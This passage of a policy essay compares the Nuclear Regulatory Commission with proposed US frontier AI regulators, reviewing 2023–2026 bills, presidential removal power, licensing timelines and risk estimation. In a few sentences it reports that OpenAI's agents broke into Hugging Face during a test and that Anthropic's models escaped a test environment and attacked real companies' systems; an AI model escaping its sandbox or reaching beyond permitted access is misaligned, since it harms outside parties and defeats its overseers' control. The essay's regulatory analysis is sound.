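The last four seem the most useful, because a President can't get round them by replacing commissioners. But they are better at stopping unlawful decisions than at encouraging good ones. A judge can reject a licence that the evidence doesn't support, but won't notice that an engineer stopped asking questions early or that the commissioners chose the weaker of two lawful rules.

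Congress could add another barrier by requiring a larger majority for an agency's decisions, as the Congressional Research Service suggests, so that at least one member from outside the President's party has to agree. For a five-member NRC that would mean four votes, and a President would gain nothing by leaving the minority's seats empty. But two members could then block any decision, and most of the NRC's votes were already late. Such a law would also need the President's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Gorsuch calls this a ratchet, since Congress can give power away by a simple majority but may need two-thirds of each chamber to take it back.

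### Stein and the former commissioners

Stein responds to the alarm over Hanson's dismissal by arguing that the NRC was never wholly independent. Presidents have always chosen its members with policy in mind, for example to block a used-fuel repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. They have also had a say in its budget, and Congress has pressured it too. Stein does not think pressure from a President is any better or worse than pressure from Congress.

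The history supports Stein up to a point, but he and the former commissioners disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Stein does want to protect the commission's freedom to refuse a reactor when outsiders, including a presidential administration, want it approved before the safety evaluation is complete or after the evaluation has found against the design. The critics of the "rubberstamp" remark feared that kind of pressure. The two sides disagree about how much the removal clause did to prevent it.

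The removal clause probably mattered more than Stein allows. Appointments and budgets influence the commission slowly, and mostly before anyone knows which hard cases will come up. Under the clause, a commissioner chosen to loosen the rules could still vote against a bad application and keep the job. At-will removal lets a President fire that commissioner the next day, and the other members will see that the same could happen to them.

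Stein's argument about what the clause protected is stronger. The clause always allowed a President to dismiss a commissioner for neglect of duty, and Stein notes that no administration tried this even when the commission's votes were running months late. If Trump had dismissed a member for that reason, with evidence, he could have sped up the commission and left its members free to disagree with him about safety. Because he claimed the right to dismiss Hanson without proving neglect, the remaining commissioners can't protect themselves just by doing their work well and on time.

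## Proposals for an AI regulator modelled on the commission, 2023–2026

In May 2023, when NRC commissioners were still protected from dismissal, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee for an AI regulator. He said he would create an agency to license any AI project above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. He also wanted outside experts to audit the companies. His nuclear example was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites around the world. But the NRC's main power is to refuse or revoke licences, which the international agency cannot do.

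Some senators preferred to put the job inside an existing department. A bill from the 2023–24 Congress, published by GovInfo, would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee the most powerful models, along with certain chips and companies that rent out computing power. A later bill by Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (text on Congress.wiki), would have the Energy Department, which inherited the AEC's promotional side, test advanced systems. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on request, according to the summary on Congress Docket. The penalty for deploying a system without complying would be at least $1 million a day. Developers would apparently have to submit to the tests but not pass them, a much weaker requirement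 than a licence.

In June 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for an independent AI agency like the NRC. Blake Scholl, who runs the supersonic aircraft company Boom, objected that the NRC had blocked new nuclear power. That is too strong, since the NRC licensed new reactors from 2012 onwards and utilities never finished most of them. But Scholl has a point about slow reviews and changing rules. His complaint is about reactor licensing, and an independent agency doesn't have to license anything.

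### Sunstein's commission

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who ran OIRA under President Obama, made the proposal closest to the NRC model. In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), he suggests five members with a chair, because a group deliberates more than a single head and brings in more points of view. The commission could investigate companies, demand regular reports, make rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. It might have to report on the risks of AI within 90 days of its creation, perhaps with a classified version.

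He would like the commission to be independent so that it faces less political pressure, but thinks it "unlikely (but not impossible)" that Congress can still make it so after *Trump v. Slaughter*. As a substitute, he suggests the President might publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause. He admits nobody could enforce the promise. It might still have some value, because a President who broke it would have to explain why, but it would not bind the next President.

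Sunstein leaves open whether the commission should license models and whether AI companies should fund it. Without licensing, it would resemble the FTC more than the NRC, since it would mostly act on companies that were already doing something wrong. He also suggests that its rules should generally take account of costs and benefits. The NRC cannot do this when it decides what counts as adequate protection, so his commission would have a weaker safety mandate than the NRC. He calls all of this preliminary.

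### Approval before release

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the strictest bill. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written its rules. The pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

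Once the agency was running, companies would need its authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models, and its approval before deploying them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The agency could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it. A board of AI experts would advise the agency, much as the ACRS advises the NRC. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

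The ban may be broader than its name suggests. "Superintelligence" usually means a system that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks, but the bill would also cover one that matches them across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The agency could not license such a system even if its developer showed it to be safe.

MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a narrower review in the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced on 10 November. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, access to a covered model before releasing it. The NSA would have 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to check whether the model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or build a chemical,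 biological or radiological weapon. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release.

Under the Gottheimer–Lawler bill, however, a company could release its model if the government missed its deadline, so an administration that wanted the model released could let the deadline pass. An NRC applicant whose review runs late still has no licence. Delay would also stop companies under the Sanders–Casar bill, which has the opposite weakness, because a President could prolong the pause by never getting the agency running.

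Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. That is a reasonable argument for involving the NSA, but in 1946 Congress took care to give the armed services a voice in atomic energy without letting them run it. This bill would give a military agency the main say over which models reach the public, though the Commerce Department would write the regulations.

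### Audits, emergency orders and a judge

Most of the other designs would let companies release models without permission and would rely on outside auditors to find problems. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework on 7 October. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, would set standards for frontier models. The government and private groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that companies met the standards. Systems with dangerous capabilities would face closer review. Cantwell has not yet decided how to enforce the framework, and a committee aide said the penalties could be civil or criminal.

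Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the more detailed FRONTIER Act in July. Its duties grow with a company's size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on its capabilities and risks and tell the government about serious safety incidents. Companies with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and $10 billion of AI spending would have to hire an independent verification organisation with access to unredacted records at any time.

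The verifiers would judge whether a company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a looser test than "adequate protection", because a model that is useful enough could pass it and still be quite dangerous. The companies would choose and presumably pay their verifiers, and could replace a strict one. The bill partly guards against this by requiring verifiers to have federal licences and the GAO to report each year on their independence from the industry.

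A verifier that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model. To qualify, the risk would have to involve at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, so the government could stop a model for about 135 days without a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

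Commerce would always have to defend its reasons for keeping a model off the market, whereas a reactor owner has to satisfy the NRC before starting up. This difference probably matters more than the proposed fines, which could reach $10 million a day for defying an order.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan's proposed revision of the bill would require companies to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The revision would also override only state laws weaker than the federal rules, while the July bill would stop states from imposing any new duties of the same kind. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Trahan published a summary on 19 November, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported a week later that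 she had not released the text.

On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of their SAFE AI Act. It too would require safety frameworks and incident reports, use outside checkers and leave states free to set stricter rules. It would also give the government emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The announcement, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promises "strong government oversight" without naming the agency that would provide it. (Senator Mark Warner has used the same name for a separate proposal, which would have NIST test models.)

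Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to shut down models and require companies to keep the technical ability to turn their systems off. The bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured tests. Two days before Lieu introduced it, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. That breach began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

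Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a draft bill that would make it even harder to stop a model. Under the bill, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend one. Companies would have to test their models and submit to regular outside review. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports that companies could pay the evaluators if the payment did not affect the evaluators' independence. Anthropic says the draft would put into law proposals it has advocated since June.

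A judge with life tenure is better insulated from the President than any commissioner. That would protect a company against a politically motivated order, but it would not protect the public if the Commerce Secretary chose not to go to court. The courts might also want firmer proof than is available before an accident. The NRC's inspector general thought the agency's staff had wanted such proof at Davis-Besse.

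On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further than the draft. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he proposed mandatory risk assessments before training, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, and perhaps a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Casar replied that AI too powerful for people to control should be banned.

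### Who could dismiss the regulator

| Proposal | Who heads the body | Licence before release? | Who could dismiss the head | What it takes from the nuclear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein's commission | Five members, one of them chair | Left open | The President, at will, unless courts allow protection | The multi-member commission, and perhaps industry fees |
| Sanders–Casar | A cabinet secretary | Yes | The President, at will | Licensing, an expert advisory board, criminal penalties |
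| Gottheimer–Lawler | The NSA director reviews, under Commerce rules | A review, but release is allowed if it runs late | The President | Government review before operation |
| Cantwell | The director of NIST | Not specified | The President, at will | Technical standards and continuing checks |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | An Under Secretary of Commerce | No | Presumably the Commerce Secretary | Incident reports and emergency orders |
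| SAFE AI outline | Not named | Not specified | Not specified | Incident reports and emergency orders |
| Anthropic's draft | The Commerce Secretary | No | The President, at will | Incident reports, with a judge deciding on shutdowns |

None of the bills would create a body like the five-member NRC. Sunstein and Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat just elected to the Senate from Michigan, have both published plans for an independent agency. El-Sayed's plan would also ban superintelligence and make companies report breaches, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

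The FRONTIER Act gives its regulator especially little standing. The Under Secretary would write the rules, receive the incident reports and license the verifiers, but the Commerce Secretary would fill the position without Senate consent. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the bill creates the position in a single line of its definitions. Trahan could easily fix that in her new version by adding Senate confirmation, a fixed term and a budget, none of which depends on the removal power that the Supreme Court restored to the President.

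Putting the regulator in Commerce also recreates the conflict between promotion and regulation that Congress tried to end in 1974, because the department exists partly to help American companies sell their products. It already decides which advanced chips they may export. Its agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large customer of the chip maker Nvidia, on suspicion of smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the case went to the Justice Department, according to a *New York Times* account that Lau and colleagues summarise. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and passing a case to prosecutors can show that a department takes it seriously. But a department that both promotes and regulates an industry will face the same suspicion over AI models as the AEC did over reactors.

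### What the government has now

President Trump has chosen voluntary measures. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, and MeriTalk notes that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is not enforceable in court. The companies promise internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

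A few days later Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026). The President can already dismiss Clayton at will, and Congress has not given the new body power to license or inspect anyone.

The binding rules are state laws. Tam's *United States*, a guide for AI developers and their business partners, lists a California law that has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. The July version of the FRONTIER Act targeted laws like these, which is one reason its sponsors care so much about whether federal law sets a floor or a ceiling for state rules.

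### The position in Congress

No federal bill to regulate frontier AI had become law by 1 December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, which had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, and the Sanders–Casar bill were still in committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass his shutdown bill before the session ends. He will join the House Democratic leadership in January, which should help him more in the next Congress than in this one.

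Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. An NBC exit poll found that more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Cantwell is now well placed to chair the Commerce Committee. But most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in a full House. Any AI regulator created before 2029 will therefore probably need Republican votes and Trump's signature, and he has no obvious reason to accept one he could not direct.

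Democrats also have to decide which committee would oversee an AI regulator. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland has backed a joint committee on AI, the arrangement Congress used for atomic energy until 1977. But he lost the contest for Senate Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position. In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, has not ruled out a select panel on AI. Some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against the idea to protect their jurisdictions.

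## How well the nuclear precedent fits frontier AI

People who want an NRC for AI assume that the two technologies are alike in the ways that matter to a regulator. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most concern weapons, arms races or international agreements, and only a small, fairly recent group covers domestic safety regulation. Arguments about "the nuclear analogy" are therefore often about nuclear weapons, whereas a proposal to copy the NRC compares AI with a licensed power reactor.

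AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that a country either has the bomb or doesn't, while AI gives an advantage by degrees. That is a good reason not to model an AI treaty on the one that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. It may matter less for the comparison with the NRC, because a regulator can license a machine whether or not its value is all-or-nothing.

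### Where the two technologies are alike

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the think tank RAND, lists as one of the main similarities between nuclear technology and AI that governments value both for war and for commerce. The two uses are harder to tell apart in AI. An inspector can distinguish reactor fuel, at 4.5 per cent uranium-235, from bomb material, at 90 per cent, by measuring a sample. But a model that can find a flaw in a bank's software for the bank can also find it for a thief, and no measurement of the model will separate the two uses. Regulators would have to limit capabilities instead of material, such as whether a model can help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, which is one of the questions in the Gottheimer–Lawler bill. Testers can't measure capabilities as reliably as enrichment, since a model may do better when somebody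 finds a better way to prompt it.

Supporters of the comparison mainly emphasize the harm that both technologies could do. In 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a statement that called the risk from AI a priority alongside nuclear war. Vermeer objected in 2024 that planners could describe nuclear war concretely, down to the number of warheads, while accounts of an AI catastrophe lacked that detail. Daalder's *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* points to the incidents of summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic disclosed that its models had got out of a test environment three times and attacked real companies' systems. These incidents make the danger more concrete, but they are closer to the 1977 near miss at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant than to Hiroshima.

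*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford's security studies centre, argues that harm from AI would look more like nuclear winter than a nuclear strike, with effects spreading slowly and uncertainly through the world's systems. If so, the NRC's emergency arrangements would fit badly, because they put the chairman in sole command during an accident at a known site, while harm from AI could build up across thousands of users with no single site. A regulator would need a steady flow of incident reports, and Hatz describes a proposal that developers decide in advance which events they must report. The regulator would also have to make sure someone reads the reports, because the NRC had such reports in 1977 and misfiled the important one.

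Few people understood either technology at first, and the shortage of nuclear experts made Congress hesitate to split the AEC in the 1950s. An AI regulator would start in a worse position, because the AEC's regulators could draw on the government's own laboratories, while the leading AI experts mostly work for the companies that a regulator would oversee. Hatz reports one way to stretch a small staff, which is to have private auditors check a company's security and management while the public agency itself tests the most dangerous capabilities. That seems sensible, because an auditor paid by the company would be hardest to trust with those tests.

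Two fellows of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, writing in The National Interest, treat great-power rivalry as the most important similarity between nuclear power and AI. They argue that the United States in the 1950s faced a rival and a disruptive technology, as it does now, and that clear federal rules under a single regulator let private companies develop the technology safely while the country led the world. This is a good argument against fifty different state laws. But they credit the 1954 framework with results that had many causes, and the AEC used that framework to permit Fermi 1 against the advice of its own safety experts.

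The American lead in AI is also short compared with an NRC review. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14. An 18-month review would last longer than the largest gap. The risk to the lead depends on what the licence covers. A company waiting for permission to release a model could still use it to help build the next one, so under a release licence the company would lose sales before the country lost its lead. A licence for training would put the lead at risk.

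In one model of technology races that Hatz reviews, closely matched rivals are especially dangerous, and spending on safety can raise the risk if it encourages a company to deploy an immature system sooner.

The similarity best supported by the nuclear record is that officials like to promote what they regulate. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) recounts that in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race towards advanced AI, and that in 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Senator Hawley's bill would have Wright's department test the most advanced systems. Writers in *The National Interest* want regulation that encourages commercial development, which was the AEC's job and is not supposed to be the NRC's.

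Congress could apply the 1974 remedy to AI by giving the regulator no AI programme of its own, since the remedy is not specific to nuclear technology. It would probably work about as well as it did for reactors, removing one reason for leniency but leaving the regulator dependent on companies for information.

### Private companies and public secrets

In 1946 the government owned the fissile material and the plants that made it, and it controlled most of the knowledge through the rules on restricted data. Frontier AI was developed in private companies. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, observes that the investment, the intellectual property and the main actors are all in the private sector, and that these actors are competing for a market some people value at $14 quadrillion. He reasonably doubts that figure, which is more than a century of current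 world output. But even a small fraction of it would explain why companies will resist handing over their work.

Daalder wants the state to take ownership of frontier AI. His best argument is that no government lets a company own a nuclear weapon, yet governments barely regulate a technology that its own developers compare to one. He even suggests that the European Union buy Anthropic, but the other developers would keep racing if it did. Daalder finds a similar weakness in the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US offer to put atomic energy under international control, which failed because it required the one country with the bomb to trust that the others would hold back. The pollution at the AEC's weapons plants is another reason for caution about public ownership.

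The rules on secrecy would be even harder to revive. Restricted data was secret no matter who produced it, so an equivalent for AI would have to cover what thousands of engineers at competing companies already know and what researchers have already published. Vermeer's chapter on encryption suggests that such controls would be hard to enforce and to defend in court. The government tried to stop strong encryption software from spreading abroad, but it spread anyway, and American free-speech protections made the legal basis for the controls doubtful. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord's finding that Soviet spies got through the security of even the Manhattan Project, the AEC's predecessor, and concludes that AI companies should not put off safety work in the hope of keeping a secret lead.

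A duty to disclose would suit AI better than a duty to keep secrets. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025), in *When code isn't law*, would require developers to tell the regulator about their training data and how they build their models. Since 1980, NRC employees have had the right to take a neglected safety problem straight to the commissioners. An AI regulator could give its own employees the same right and extend it to the staff of AI companies.

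The years after 1954, when private companies built reactors under licence, are a closer match for AI than the state monopoly that came before. Even then, the AEC had more power over companies than an AI regulator would have, because the government owned the fuel and paid for much of the research. Washington also had to persuade companies to enter nuclear power, whereas AI companies are already in business.

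### Counting uranium, copying weights

Inventories work for plutonium because it can't be in two places at once. If a thief takes 44 pounds, the next inventory comes up 44 pounds short. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original where it was, so an inventory would find nothing missing.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) makes the same contrast at the international level. Intelligence agencies can usually see reactors, fuel and centrifuges crossing borders, but once a developer has openly released a model, nobody can do much to stop it spreading. Users can also cheaply remove a model's safety restrictions by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little more on dangerous material.

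The NRC's most effective penalty was to keep a plant shut, as it did at Millstone until the commissioners were satisfied. Several bills before Congress would let a regulator order a company to stop running an AI model on its own computers, but the regulator couldn't recall a model that other people had already downloaded. It would have to decide, before a developer publishes a model's weights, whether to allow it.

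Many researchers would track chips instead of weights. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips, physical objects that only a few companies can make. Hatz describes the case for treating chips somewhat as nuclear inspectors treat fissile material, but notes two main limits. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation, and tracking them does nothing to contain copies of a model that has already been trained. One researcher in her review, who studied nuclear arms control, still thinks inspectors could make checking on AI no harder than problems they have handled before if they concentrate on hardware.

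Vermeer advises policymakers to be wary of any system that depends heavily on controlling software or model weights, and thinks the nuclear model will have limited use for AI if regulators can't find physical assets to control. Chips partly meet that need for as long as the best models require enormous computing power. Controlling chips is less effective against people who use a finished model. As RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023), a commentary from a Singapore research school, points out, a criminal can do so from any ordinary office.

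Copying also makes testing easier for the regulator. Nobody could test emergency cooling by breaking a pipe in a working power plant, so the AEC relied on small-scale physical models and disputed calculations. An AI regulator can ask for an exact copy of a model and try to elicit its worst behavior. The results will apply to every other copy, though they may not predict how the model behaves with new tools or inventive users.

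### An 18-month review and a seven-week lead

Trump's order gives the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor, a short time for a machine that may run for decades in much the same form. Frontier models lose their lead much sooner. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capability index, which combines benchmark results, for about a year after its release in March 2023. Since then, the median leading model has stayed at the top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. At that rate, the index would have about eleven new leaders during a single 18-month review.

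The average, like the median, is about seven weeks. The lead changed hands 17 times in the roughly 122 weeks between February 2024 and July 2026, when Epoch AI published its analysis.

If every developer needed a licence, the eleven models would not overtake the applicant's, because they would all be in the same queue. The regulator would have about eleven record-setting models under review at any time, along with all the models that set no record. The public would be using models at least 18 months old, while the companies worked privately with newer ones. A licence required only for public release would also not cover accidents during testing, such as the Hugging Face breach.

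OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. An 18-month review that began that day would have ended in February 2027. By 23 April 2026, when the review would have been less than half finished, OpenAI had released at least four newer versions. On 20 April, the Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6, a model whose weights anyone could download. It scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, though the difference is within the margin of error. In nuclear terms, a foreign company would have been giving away a comparable reactor while the NRC was still reviewing the original. This was not unusually fast. Epoch estimates that since January 2026 the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average.

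A sensible regulator would probably do fewer than eleven full reviews. Some of the leading models were modest updates of earlier ones, and the regulator could treat these like amendments to a nuclear plant's licence, which don't require a new application. But it would then need a rule to distinguish updates from new models, and companies would have a strong incentive to call their models updates.

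Shorter reviews make the queue manageable. The table applies the rate of one new leader every seven weeks to the NRC's two deadlines and the two limits in the Gottheimer–Lawler bill.

| Length of review | Record-setting models under review at once |
|---|---|
| 18 months (new reactor) | 11 |
| 12 months (reactor licence renewal) | 7 |
| 60 days (bill, with extension) | 1.2 |
| 30 days (bill, without extension) | 0.6 |

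In 30 days, testers can run the tests they already have, but they are unlikely to discover a danger that nobody has thought of. The NRC's contested hearings and two-step approval would not fit in that time.

Licensing the developer is the more promising approach. A regulator could examine a company's security, testing and record of reporting incidents, then grant a licence for several years with conditions that apply to every model the company makes. Each new model would need only a short check against those conditions. Outsiders could contest the licence and the testing standards at a normal pace, because neither would change every seven weeks.

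Licensing a developer tells the public less about any particular model than licensing each model would. It also relies on the company to follow its own procedures when a release is urgent, much as the NRC relied on FirstEnergy's account of its own plant at Davis-Besse. The regulator might hesitate to use its main penalty, because revoking the licence of a company with hundreds of millions of customers would be harder than idling a reactor. The law would therefore need milder penalties too, such as suspending one model or requiring approval for the next.

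Data centres resemble reactors more than models do. They are large, expensive and fixed in one place, so an inspector can visit them, and a licence could require their owners to guard model weights and report very large training runs. But a regulator would learn almost nothing from licensing a data centre about how a model trained there will behave. Licensing data centres makes sense as a way to enforce rules on developers, but it would be a poor substitute for those rules.

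### Risk without a failure rate

Engineers can estimate how likely a reactor accident is by breaking it into steps. For example, if a large pipe broke once in 1,000 years of operation and emergency cooling failed in one of every 100 such breaks, this sequence would damage the core once in 100,000 years. Engineers add up the frequencies of every sequence they can think of, and the NRC can compare the total with its target of one damaged core per 10,000 years.

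No accepted method gives a comparable figure for frontier AI. An engineer can test a valve and count how often it sticks, but a model has no list of parts with known failure rates. Judge and colleagues explain that its behaviour comes from training, not from a design that someone can check against a rule. Multiplying the probabilities of each step also works only if one failure does not make the next more likely, and a person who misuses a model will look for cases where its safeguards fail together. The leading model also changes every seven weeks, and the record of an old model may not apply to its successor.

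The best reply from supporters of the nuclear model is that nuclear regulators also began without numerical estimates of risk. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) traces the method for making them to a 1969 paper by the engineer Chauncey Starr. The first full estimate, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, covered the chances of core damage, a release from the containment building, and illness and death. It had weak data on equipment reliability and left out several causes of accidents, including earthquakes and ageing parts, and the NRC backed away from it in 1979. By then the AEC and the NRC had been licensing power reactors on expert judgement for more than twenty years.

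An AI regulator could start work without a numerical estimate of the risk, but the early years of reactor licensing are not very encouraging about relying on judgement alone. In the emergency cooling dispute, the AEC's own experts disagreed about whether its calculations meant anything. Estimates of reactor risk improved because the plants stayed much the same while the evidence built up, but AI models keep changing.

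Without a numerical estimate of risk, an AI regulator would have no counterpart to the NRC's numerical safety goals or to its test of whether a required change is worth its cost. Some of the writers Hatz covers propose "affirmative safety", under which a developer must show that it keeps certain risks below limits set in advance. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the company, as the NRC does with a utility, but the risks would still have to be measured. In practice the limits would probably apply to what a model can do in tests, because testers can observe that. Judge and colleagues would fund research into systems whose safety can be proved mathematically, and would give the regulator power to intervene quickly until such systems exist.

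Insurance is unlikely to supply the missing estimate of the risk. Researchers have looked at nuclear liability law as a model for AI catastrophes, but insurers would have no more accident history to base prices on than they had for reactors in 1956. A liability cap like the one in the Price–Anderson Act would also bring back that law's weak incentives to prevent accidents.

Even with a good estimate of the risk, the public would still have to decide how much to accept. Starr held that the amount of risk people accept can't be separated from how they perceive it. Experts who don't fear for their jobs are well placed to estimate a risk, but they have no special claim to decide how much of it everyone else should bear. Congress left that decision to the commission for reactors, but it could set the limits for AI itself, though it would have to keep revising them.

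### What scholars take from the comparison

Hatz concludes that the nuclear analogy is useful even where the technologies differ. It gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, provides examples of failed policies to avoid, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. Researchers also learn something when they find that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it helps little in choosing a model for a regulator, because a comparison that is useful whether or not it fits can't show which precedent is closest. Some of the scholars she reviews also admit that there is only one nuclear history to learn from, and that nobody can rerun it with a different agency in charge.

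Vermeer suggests different governance models for different kinds of AI. Systems that could do serious harm, cost a great deal to build and depend on physical assets might suit the nuclear model, though he is thinking more of an international structure than a domestic regulator. Systems that are dangerous but easy to obtain might suit the approach biologists took to genetic engineering in the 1970s. The biologists voluntarily stopped certain experiments, met at Asilomar in California in 1975, and resumed under agreed safety rules. That consensus did not last, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, whose creation violated his country's regulations.

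Vermeer's categories are useful, but the same capability can move from one to another. If downloadable models stay about four months behind the frontier, only a few companies can afford a dangerous ability at first, when a licence could control it, but eventually almost anyone can get it. A nuclear-style regulator could hold it back for a while, which would be valuable if others used the time to repair software or prepare defences. Gibbons reaches a similar conclusion by a different route, arguing that the government needs time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

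She is sceptical of most nuclear comparisons but finds one helpful. An American President can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that may later help other people do great harm. In both cases one person has too much power. A five-member commission that had to approve such releases would spread the decision among several people. This argument for the NRC's structure doesn't depend on AI resembling uranium. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, however, the President could dismiss members over their votes, so the decision might end up with the same person whose power over nuclear weapons worries her.

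Aviation and drug regulation are the main alternatives to the nuclear model. Aviation regulators approve one design for many identical aircraft. Drug regulators rely on trials of substances they may not fully understand, and people who test AI models are in a similar position. Daalder reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the most powerful systems may soon resemble nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon, rather than aeroplanes. If so, nuclear history would be the best guide to the politics and security of frontier AI, but drug trials might still be the better guide to testing it.
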